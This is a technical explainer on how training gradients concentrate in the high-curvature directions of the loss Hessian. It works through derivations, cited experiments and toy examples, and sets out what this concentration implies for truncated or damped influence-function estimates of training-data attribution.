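# Why training gradients concentrate in the steepest directions of the loss, and what this means for influence estimates

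## Curvature, gradients and influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for linear models and small datasets, and Koh and Liang (2017) extended it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Engineers use it to trace a bad prediction to the training data behind it, or to find wrong labels. The calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, which for a network with millions of parameters is too large to write out or invert.

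One way around the problem is to keep only the few directions in which the loss curves most. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) does this, citing the observation that the gradient tends to lie almost wholly in those directions during training. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) also reports this. The central question here is whether containing most of the gradient implies that those directions contain most of the influence.

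### A valley with two parameters

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a single number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. Suppose a network had only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its loss were

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10a^2 + 0.01b^2\right).$$

This loss surface is a long valley, steep along $a$ and almost flat along $b$, with its lowest point at $(0,0)$.

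The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, here $(10a,\ 0.01b)$. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. At the point $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(10,\ 0.01)$, which points almost entirely along the steep $a$ direction, even though the minimum is equally far away in $a$ and $b$.

The Hessian is the square table of the loss's second derivatives. For this valley it has 10 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is called the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. The valley's eigenvectors are the two axes. In a real network each eigenvector mixes many parameters, but the eigenvectors are still at right angles to one another, so any gradient can be split into one component per eigenvector.

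Multiplying the gradient at $(1,1)$ by the inverse Hessian divides each component by its curvature. The result is $(10/10,\ 0.01/0.01) = (1,1)$, which is exactly the displacement from the minimum. The steep direction dominates the raw gradient, but after the division the steep and flat directions contribute equally. Influence functions also divide gradient components by curvature in this way.

### The spectrum of a trained classifier

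In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the Hessian's spectrum, the list of all its eigenvalues, for networks small enough for an exact calculation. They trained some of the networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and others on two clouds of points in the plane. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were at or close to zero, with a few large positive outliers. The two-cloud task had two outliers. Enlarging the network from 18 parameters to 434 added only eigenvalues at or near zero. The outliers depended on the data, and grew when the clouds were spread until they overlapped.

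Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the number of classes, using 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters of random points. In the results they plotted, the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap equalled the number of classes. One outlier per class is a rule of thumb, though, because the counts in their fuller table do not always match. For networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and full-batch training, an elbow in the plot gave counts within one of the number of classes. For networks with tanh units, the largest gap came after the second or third eigenvalue, whether the data had 2 classes or 20.

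The general pattern of a bulk and outliers in the Hessian spectrum has held up well. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, lists later observations of it across many architectures and datasets, and shows the same pattern in regression, which has no classes. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated spectra for language models with up to 100 billion parameters. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so results from small classifiers are of little use for predicting how many outliers its spectrum will have.

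The *dominant subspace* is the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors, where $k$ is often near the number of classes. The *bulk subspace* consists of all directions orthogonal to it. The *alignment* of a gradient is the share of its squared length that lies in the dominant subspace. In the valley, with $k = 1$, the gradient at $(1,1)$ has an alignment of 0.999999.

### Three gradients

The training loss is an average over examples, so "gradient" can refer to three different vectors. The *per-example gradient* is the gradient of one example's loss. The *mean gradient* is the average of these over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, follows a *mini-batch gradient*, the average over a small random sample of perhaps 64 examples. This equals the mean gradient plus sampling noise.

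At a minimum of the average loss, the mean gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. The per-example gradients need not be zero. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, two data points at 1 and 3, and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ for a data point $x$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 2$, where the per-example gradients are $+1$ and $-1$, which average to zero.

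In real networks, however, training stops when the mean gradient is small but not exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues, for example, stopped their 2016 two-cloud experiments with a gradient of length around $10^{-4}$. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also note in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) that when a model fits every training example almost perfectly, the loss of each example has almost no slope with respect to the model's outputs. The per-example gradients then shrink too, though the worst-fitted examples tend to keep the largest ones.

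Gur-Ari and colleagues trained with mini-batches but measured alignment using the gradient over the entire training set. Their evidence therefore concerns a different vector from the per-example gradients that influence functions use.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang start from a model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. They give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and ask how far the minimum moves. At the new minimum $\hat\theta + \Delta$ the gradient of the new objective must be zero:

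$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

For a small shift, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)$ is roughly $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The first of these terms is the mean gradient at the old minimum, which is zero. Dropping products of the two small quantities $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon g \approx 0$, where $g$ is the per-example gradient of $z$ at $\hat\theta$, and so

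$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g.$$

Every example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$ and moves the parameters by $\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$. To find the effect on some other example, the *query*, one multiplies by the gradient $q$ of the query's loss. Leaving out the constant $1/n$, this gives the *influence score*

$$q^\top H^{-1} g .$$

A positive score means that removing the training example would raise the query's loss, so the example was helping. Koh and Liang's definition has the opposite sign because they describe adding weight to the example. The mean gradient doesn't appear in the score because it vanishes at a minimum and so drops out of the derivation.

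The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, and that training has reached the minimum. Logistic regression with a regularisation penalty meets these conditions. For such a model trained on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes they measured by removing examples and retraining. Neural networks violate the convexity and convergence assumptions, and many also have losses that are not twice differentiable.

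Writing the score in the basis of eigenvectors makes its structure plain. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_i$ its curvature, then

$$q^\top H^{-1} g = \sum_i \frac{(q\cdot v_i)\,(g\cdot v_i)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each direction contributes the product of the query's and the training example's gradient components, divided by the curvature. A direction with curvature 10 gets a weight of 0.1, and a direction with curvature 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of how strongly the other training examples resist a change in the parameters. In a flat direction they resist very little, so one example can move the parameters a long way. *Truncation*, which means computing influence only in the dominant subspace, gives zero weight to the flat directions that the formula weights most heavily.

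Truncation could still be accurate despite this. The gradients' components in the flat directions may be so small that they contribute little even with a weight of 100. For two different examples, the products in the sum can also be positive or negative, so they may cancel. Both possibilities need to be tested by measurement.

### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Because the formula divides by the curvature, it is undefined where the curvature is zero. Where the curvature is tiny, a small error in the eigenvalue becomes a large error in the score. Trained networks also have some negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss still curves downward.

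The usual repair is *damping*, which adds a positive constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue before inverting, so a direction's weight becomes $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$. This has the same effect on the formula as an extra penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Koh and Liang used $\delta = 0.01$ to test a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

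Damping barely affects directions whose curvature is far above $\delta$, while directions whose curvature is far below $\delta$ all get a weight near $1/\delta$. A large damping constant therefore suppresses flat directions gradually, whereas truncation removes them entirely. Programs can also add damping without the user noticing. Many compute the inverse iteratively, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts roughly like additional damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. A thousand steps of size 0.01 add damping of about 0.1, which is ten times the curvature of the valley floor.

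A second repair replaces the Hessian itself. For a network with one output $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that depends on that output, the Hessian of a single example's loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

Averaging the first part over the training set gives the *Gauss–Newton matrix*. The common losses are convex in the output, so $\ell''$ is never negative and the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The second part involves the curvature of the network function and shrinks as the slope $\ell'$ goes to zero, as it does on well-fitted examples. The Hessian's negative eigenvalues must all come from this second part, and Sagun and colleagues found in 2017 that after training they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. Most current work on influence, including that of Wang and colleagues, uses the Gauss–Newton matrix with damping.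 Hong and colleagues caution that the discarded second part may hold curvature information that matters for influence, even if optimisers do well without it.

The structure of the Gauss–Newton matrix may also explain why most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are large. Each example contributes one direction, $\nabla f$, so the matrix must have many zero eigenvalues when the network has more parameters than examples. If examples of one class have similar $\nabla f$, a few directions will account for most of the curvature. Arjevani accepts this explanation only in part, because many eigenvalues remain near zero even when examples far outnumber parameters and the counting argument no longer applies. Arjevani instead traces the pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the learning problem, whose repeated eigenvalues split apart when the symmetry breaks.

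Even the Gauss–Newton matrix is too large to store, because a model with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries. Many methods therefore treat each layer separately and ignore the curvature that couples layers. Granziol and Juarev report that in mid-sized language models, such layer-by-layer approximations of the Hessian can have errors about as large as the matrix itself. A poor influence estimate may therefore have several causes besides the choice of directions.

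### Two ways to test an influence estimate

The first test is to find wrong labels. The *self-influence* of an example is its influence score on its own loss, $g^\top H^{-1} g$, which approximates how much worse the model would fit the example if trained without it. A mislabelled example should score high, since nothing else in the data supports its label. Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels in 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, and found that checking emails in order of self-influence uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

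Schioppa and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark for influence methods. They gave random new labels to 20 per cent of a set of digit images before training, then ranked all the images by self-influence. Two numbers summarise such a ranking. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is calculated by finding, at each corrupted example, the fraction of the list up to and including that example that is corrupted, then averaging those fractions. Guessing gives about 0.2 here. Average precision falls more than AUC when many clean examples rank near the top of the list.

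This test takes little compute because it needs only one trained model, but it is indirect. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn that the test's results may depend too much on the particulars of the detection task. The test also doesn't measure the influence of one example on another, which is what most users want to know. Self-influence multiplies a gradient by itself, so each term in its sum over directions is a square divided by a curvature. When the curvatures are positive, no term is negative, so the terms can't cancel.

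Testing influence estimates directly requires retraining. Removing a single example is a poor test because random differences between training runs can hide its small effect. Park and colleagues instead proposed the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). To compute it, one trains a new model on each of many random subsets of the training data and records its output on a query, such as how strongly it favours the correct class. The influence method predicts that output by adding up the scores of all the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means that its predictions were no better than chance.

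Wang and colleagues used 100 queries and 100 subsets, each with half the training data, and one of their experiments required fine-tuning 1,000 copies of the language model GPT-2. Their influence estimates reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. LDS depends only on how the scores rank the subsets, so multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it. The relative weights of the directions can change the ranking, so LDS can detect damage done by truncation or heavy damping. Its main limitation is that it assumes the effects of examples add up, which fails when the data contains two near-duplicates and either would suffice alone.

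### An example spectrum

Per-example gradients $g$ are closely related to curvature in a model that fits its data well. For a classifier whose loss is the negative log probability of the correct label, the average of $g g^\top$ would equal the average Hessian exactly if the labels were drawn at random from the model's own predictions. This follows from differentiating twice the identity that the probabilities sum to one. The average under these sampled labels is called the Fisher information matrix, and for common losses it is identical to the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) explains that near convergence, if the model's predictions match the distribution of the real labels, the covariance of the actual per-example gradients also approximates the Hessian. The typical squared component of a per-example gradient along $v_i$ is then about $\lambda_i$.

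The gradient covariance only roughly matches the Gauss–Newton matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that practical models are unlikely to meet the conditions for a match. For example, if a two-class model gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, its squared gradients with respect to the output are $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, while the Gauss–Newton matrix uses $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about a hundred times more. The covariance then has the right proportions between directions but the wrong scale, and when confidence varies between examples, the proportions shift as well. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports a robust positive relation between gradient covariance and the Hessian, but not a linear one. Gradients do have larger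 components in steep directions, but exact proportionality to the curvature is an idealisation.

With that idealisation, a made-up spectrum of 1,000 directions is enough to illustrate the arguments about truncation. Ten have curvature 10 and form the dominant subspace, and the other 990 have curvature 0.01.

| | Each of the 10 steep directions | Each of the 990 flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 0.01 |
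| Typical squared gradient component | 10 | 0.01 |
| Weight in the influence score, no damping | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weight with damping 0.01 | 0.0999 | 50 |
| Weight with damping 1 | 0.091 | 0.99 |

A typical per-example gradient has a squared length of $10 \times 10 = 100$ in the steep directions and $990 \times 0.01 = 9.9$ in the flat ones. Its alignment with the steep subspace, which contains 1 per cent of the directions, is therefore 100/109.9, or 91 per cent. Its squared component in a flat direction is a thousand times smaller than in a steep one. Without damping, a flat direction also has a thousand times the weight of a steep one, so each direction contributes equally to self-influence. Real spectra fall off more gradually, and real gradients need not follow the curvature so closely.

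## How much of the gradient lies in the top directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues tracked the alignment of the mean gradient $g$ throughout training, setting $k$ to the number of classes. They write it as

$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

where $g_{\text{top}}$ is the part of $g$ inside the dominant subspace. A random direction in a network with $p$ parameters would have an alignment of about $k/p$. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and classified the ten digits of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. It has about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction would score roughly 0.0001.

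They also trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained all three networks with plain SGD and took the measurements on the entire training set. The Lanczos method finds the Hessian's top eigenvectors from repeated products $Hv$, without building the full matrix. Each product is computed by differentiating the scalar $g\cdot v$.

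In every case $f_{\text{top}}$ started low and climbed close to 1 early in training. Before the first step, the top 20 eigenvectors of the digit network accounted for 20 per cent of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top 10 accounted for 93 per cent and the next 10 for 1 per cent. The gradient had components along many of the top 10 eigenvectors and did not converge to any single one.

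Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, found a similar drop after about the tenth eigenvector in a network of nearly the same shape. Inside the subspace, they found that the gradient favoured the eigenvectors with the largest curvature, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues saw no preferred direction. Marjankowska and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of mini-batch gradients.

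### A cheaper proxy

Finding eigenvectors is slow, so Gur-Ari and colleagues tested most of their variations with a quantity that needs only one Hessian-vector product:

$$\text{overlap}(g,Hg) = \frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert Hg\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $Hg$. To see what value to expect, take a vector inside the dominant subspace whose components along the $k$ eigenvectors are all $+1$ or $-1$. Its overlap is

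$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{k\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the top curvatures rise in equal steps, so that $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i$. For large $k$, the sum of the $\lambda_i$ is about $k^2/2$ and the sum of their squares is about $k^3/3$, which gives an overlap of $\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.87$. The exact sums for $k=10$ give 0.89. A vector with equal components in all 1,000 directions of the example spectrum would have an overlap of only 0.11.

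If the bulk curvatures are zero, the overlap also gives a lower bound on the alignment. Then $Hg = Hg_{\text{top}}$, so $g^\top Hg$ is at most $\lVert g_{\text{top}}\rVert\,\lVert Hg\rVert$, and $f_{\text{top}}$ is at least the square of the overlap. The last column below lists this bound, computed from the averages that Gur-Ari and colleagues report for the final 1,000 steps of training.

| Data and network | Variation | Mean overlap | Lowest alignment, if the bulk is flat |
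|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | none | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, fully connected | smooth activation function | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, fully connected | learning rate 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, fully connected | batch size 256 instead of 64 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, fully connected | random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
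| CIFAR-10, convolutional | dropout, batch normalisation, extra layer | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam optimiser | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Noisy sine curve, fully connected | regression, batch size 100 | 0.99 | no classes to fix $k$ |

The values of 0.86 and 0.89 are ambiguous because they could easily come from a vector wholly inside the dominant subspace or from one with a fifth of its squared length outside it. The paper also plots $f_{\text{top}}$ itself for Adam and for random labels on MNIST, and in both cases it again rose and stayed high. The experiments include batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, only in combination with other changes, and later work linked it to weaker concentration.

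The regression result is harder to interpret, because the overlap is also 1 when the gradient lies along a single *flat* eigenvector. In the two-parameter valley, for example, one step from $(1,1)$ with learning rate 0.1 lands at $(0,\ 0.999)$, where the gradient points entirely along the flat axis, so its overlap is 1 and its alignment is 0. Gur-Ari and colleagues note that in linear regression, gradient descent turns the gradient towards the eigenvector with the least curvature. Their regression network was not linear, but an overlap of 0.99 is still weak evidence that its gradient lay in the steepest directions.

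### The subspace that persists

High alignment at every step would mean less if the dominant subspace kept changing, since training could then wander through many dimensions in succession. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore compared the subspace at step $t$ with the one at a later step $t'$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert P^{(t)} v_i^{(t')}\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $P^{(t)}$ projects onto the earlier subspace and $v_i^{(t')}$ is a later eigenvector. The result is the average share of the later eigenvectors that lies in the earlier subspace. It is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal.

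From about step 100, in all three networks, the subspace spanned by the top ten eigenvectors kept a substantial overlap with its later versions, even over intervals much longer than 100 steps. The overlap for the subspace spanned by eigenvectors 11 to 20 decayed quickly. Average persistence was roughly constant for subspaces of up to nine dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, and fell steadily from ten dimensions onwards.

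The subspace persisted, but individual eigenvectors inside it sometimes rotated quickly. Persistence may also depend on the optimiser. Marjankowska and colleagues followed the leading eigenvector for 100,000 steps and found that it gradually stabilised under SGD but kept turning under Adam, until its cosine with its earlier direction was almost as low as the average between the leading eigenvectors of two separately initialised networks, which is about 0.05. Rotation inside a fixed ten-dimensional subspace would typically leave a cosine of about 0.25, so the subspace itself may drift under Adam. Adam's steps also differ from the gradient, because Adam averages past gradients and rescales the update to each parameter. The cosine between its steps and the leading eigenvectors stayed below 0.1, so even if the gradient aligns closely with those eigenvectors under Adam, the parameters do not necessarily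 move along them.

### Two classes, solved exactly

Gur-Ari and colleagues explain why the number of classes matters using a model simple enough to solve, softmax regression with two equally common classes. Softmax regression gives each class $y$ a weight vector $\theta_y$, computes a score (or *logit*) $\theta_y\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Every input of the first class is the same vector $\mu_1$, and every input of the second is $\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors in $d$ dimensions.

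The loss depends on the weights only through two margins, $u = (\theta_1-\theta_2)\cdot\mu_1$ and $v = (\theta_2-\theta_1)\cdot\mu_2$, which measure how strongly the model favours the correct class on each input:

$$L = \tfrac12\log(1+e^{-u}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{-v}).$$

The model has $2d$ weights, but the loss depends on them only through two margins. The loss doesn't change in the remaining $2d-2$ directions, so the slope and curvature there are both zero. The Hessian has two non-zero eigenvalues, one per class, and the gradient's alignment is exactly 1 from the start.

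With a small learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent approximately follows $d\theta/dt = -\eta\nabla L$. Because $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are orthogonal, each margin evolves on its own:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{u}} \approx \eta e^{-u}\quad\text{once } u \text{ is large.}$$

The solution is $u = \log(\eta t + c_1)$, where the constant $c_1$ depends on the starting point, and $v$ has the same form with its own constant. Putting these into the derivatives of the loss gives, at late times,

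$$\nabla_{\theta_1}L \approx \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{2\eta t},\qquad \nabla_{\theta_2}L = -\nabla_{\theta_1}L,\qquad \lambda_1\approx\lambda_2\approx\frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

The gradient and the curvature shrink together, and the dominant subspace stays fixed. The paper's final formula for the gradient mistakenly has a factor of 2 where it should have ½.

The model assumes identical inputs within a class, orthogonal class means and a continuous-time approximation. The authors relaxed the first two assumptions in simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and up to ten classes. When they scattered the inputs slightly around their class means, the bulk acquired small non-zero curvatures and the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace. With $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ directions start with some curvature, and $k$ of them become dominant during training.

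The authors raise an objection to this themselves. A gradient descent step turns $g$ into approximately $(I-\eta H)g$. For a small learning rate, this shrinks the components in the steepest directions fastest, so alignment should fall, as it did in the valley. They reply that a gradient has no component in an exactly flat direction, and that the approximation may fail over many steps. But real networks also have many directions with small positive curvature, where the gradient need not vanish, so the rise of $f_{\text{top}}$ still needs a fuller explanation.

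The model is also of limited use for studying influence. Every example in it is either $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$, so the per-example gradients also lie in the two steep directions, and truncation would discard nothing.

### Class structure in deep networks

In real networks, the number of outlier eigenvalues depends on the number of classes in the labels. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that only two large eigenvalues remained when they relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, but that there were still ten when they randomly shuffled the original ten labels.

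*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traced the outliers to averages over classes. For a softmax classifier, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a weighted sum of terms $\delta\delta^\top$, with one vector $\delta$ for each combination of a training example and a possible label. Each $\delta$ is, up to scale, the gradient the example would have if it carried that label. In trained networks these vectors cluster by the example's true class. Each cluster's centre adds a large eigenvalue because the matrix is built without subtracting any means.

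Made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose every vector in a cluster is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each of length 1, and the individual parts point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Averaged over many examples, the shared part contributes a curvature of 1 in a single direction, while the individual parts contribute 0.001 in each of the 1,000 dimensions.

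Papyan trained three convolutional architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with training sets of many sizes, and two larger networks on the ImageNet photographs. With $C$ classes, the top $C$ eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix were close to those calculated from the $C$ class centres alone. A follow-up, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020), tested the explanation by subtracting the class-mean part from the matrix of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which made the $C$ outliers disappear. It also identified a group of about $C^2$ smaller eigenvalues, which come from pairings of a true class with another possible label. The analysis assumes classes of equal size and the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log probability of the correct label).

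These results explain the outliers, but not why the gradient lies among them. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, point out that the mean gradient and the Gauss–Newton matrix are both built from the gradients of the logits with respect to the parameters. In the networks they measured, the gradients of any one logit were similar across examples, while those of different logits were nearly orthogonal. They built a random model with only this property, using 10 classes, 300 examples and 1,000 parameters, and found that 71 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay in the span of the top ten eigenvectors. The model involves no training and treats logits and logit gradients as independent, so this clustering alone can produce strong alignment, though less than the 93 per cent that Gur-Ari and colleagues measured in a real network.

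The random model has $C-1$ outliers because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which removes one direction of curvature. This may be why persistence broke at nine dimensions and not ten. The clustering also changes during training. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes grouping by logit at initialisation and by true class at the minimum, and Papyan saw a similar switch on ImageNet after 10 to 18 passes through the data. Grouping by class would give $C$ centres, so it is not surprising that the count varies between $C-1$ and $C$.

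Class averages only roughly match the individual eigenvectors. In a CIFAR-10 network with 60,000 parameters, *Quasi-Newton's method in the class gradient defined high-curvature subspace* (2020) matched the gradient of each class with one of the top ten eigenvectors and found a cosine of about 0.36. That is far above chance but well below 1, the value for identical directions. Even so, two sets of vectors can span the same subspace without any pair coinciding.

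### What has been proved

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces*, proved a form of alignment for softmax regression with noisy inputs. Each input is one of $k$ class means plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\lambda$ in every coordinate ($\lambda$ here measures signal against noise and is not a curvature). The theorem assumes that

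- the class means are linearly independent and the number of classes stays fixed as the dimension $d$ grows;
- the noise is small enough, and the test set used to compute the Hessian has at least a sufficiently large multiple of $d$ examples;
- SGD uses each training example once, with a step size of order $1/d$ or less and a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

Then, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, each class's weight vector soon lies almost entirely in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors of its own block of the Hessian, and stays there. The error is of order $1/\lambda$ plus a term that longer training can make arbitrarily small. The proof shows that the weights and the outlier eigenvectors both lie close to the span of the class means.

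A second theorem covers a two-layer network on a problem that no single layer can solve. Four clusters of points form two classes, and the clusters of each class lie on opposite sides of the origin. Alignment occurs separately in each layer, with two top eigenvectors for the first and four for the second. In the second layer of a wide network, the four outlier eigenvalues are absent at initialisation and emerge during training. Sometimes SGD converges to a poor classifier that fails to distinguish some clusters. Fewer outliers then appear, and the weights still align with the corresponding eigenvectors, so alignment does not show that learning has succeeded.

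The theorems concern the weight vector, not the mean gradient or per-example gradients. In the one-layer model, an example's gradient with respect to any class's weights is a multiple of the input. The simulations that accompany the first theorem use $d=1000$, $k=10$ and $\lambda=10$, so a typical input has a squared length of about 101, of which 100 is noise. Only about 2 of the 101 lies in the span of the class means. The weights can therefore have an alignment near 1 while a typical per-example gradient has an alignment of about 0.02. Averaging over many examples cancels most of the noise, so the mean gradient can be much better aligned than the per-example gradients.

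Outliers do not always appear either. In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) calculated exactly when they do in the one-layer model. With all weights at zero, equally common classes and orthogonal means of length 1, the Hessian blocks have outliers above the bulk only if $\lambda$ exceeds $k/\sqrt{\phi}$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $\phi$ is the number of examples per input dimension. For three classes and four examples per dimension, the threshold is 1.5. Just below that value, an outlier can still emerge during training.

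### The inference to a tiny subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from the high alignment and the persistent subspace that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. They argued that a small step $-\eta g$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, while the projected step $-\eta g_{\text{top}}$ changes it by about $-\eta\lVert g_{\text{top}}\rVert^2$, which is $f_{\text{top}}$ times as much. If $f_{\text{top}}$ is 0.93, the projected step should achieve 93 per cent of the decrease. They also suggested a reduced form of Newton's method that moves the parameters by $-H_{\text{top}}^{-1}g_{\text{top}}$. Truncated influence estimates apply the same partial inverse to per-example gradients.

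The authors made the inference conditional on the linear approximation and warned that projecting every update might disturb the subspace. Later work gives reason for that caution. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) describes the projected update as ineffective at reducing the loss, and AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) argue in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that training does not generally move along the steepest directions.

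The argument is first-order, meaning that it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature. With curvature included, the step's component along eigenvector $v_i$ changes the loss by

$$-\eta\,(g\cdot v_i)^2\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2}\right).$$

The correction is negligible in flat directions but can be decisive in steep ones. In the valley at $(1,1)$, a step with learning rate 0.2 moves $a$ from 1 to $-1$, which is at the same height on the opposite wall. The steep direction therefore contributes nothing to the decrease in the loss, even though it has 99.9999 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

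## The 2019 study of batch normalization and gradient concentration

Gur-Ari and colleagues varied batch normalisation only together with other changes, so their results don't isolate its effect. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) trained the same networks with and without batch normalisation, and found that the outlier eigenvalues of the Hessian and the concentration of the gradient both largely subside with it. They also proved that sampling noise produces concentration in a simple model of SGD, and regarded concentration as an obstacle to training.

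Batch normalisation takes the values of one unit across a mini-batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. It speeds up the training of image classifiers considerably, but in 2019 researchers still disagreed about why.

### Estimating a whole spectrum

The Lanczos runs in the previous section returned only the top eigenvectors. We need the density of all the eigenvalues to see how far the outliers are from the bulk and how much total curvature the bulk holds. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated this density with *stochastic Lanczos quadrature*, a decades-old method from numerical analysis. For a Hessian $H$ with $n$ rows, it works as follows.

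1. Draw a random vector $v$ of length about 1. It favours no direction, so its squared component along each eigenvector is $1/n$ on average.
2. Multiply by $H$ repeatedly, and make each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After $m$ steps this gives $m$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Form $T = V^\top H V$. This matrix has only $m$ rows, and its non-zero entries all lie on the main diagonal or right beside it.
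4. Compute the eigenvalues $\ell_j$ of $T$. The square of the first entry of each eigenvector of $T$ gives a weight $\omega_j$.
5. Draw a narrow bell curve at each $\ell_j$, scaled by $\omega_j$, and add the curves up. Repeat with other random vectors and average.

The small matrix can stand in for the large one because of an exact identity. For every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2m-1$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j\,p(\ell_j) = v^\top p(H)\,v .$$

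A polynomial of high enough degree approximates a bell curve very closely, and 90 steps cover degrees up to 179.

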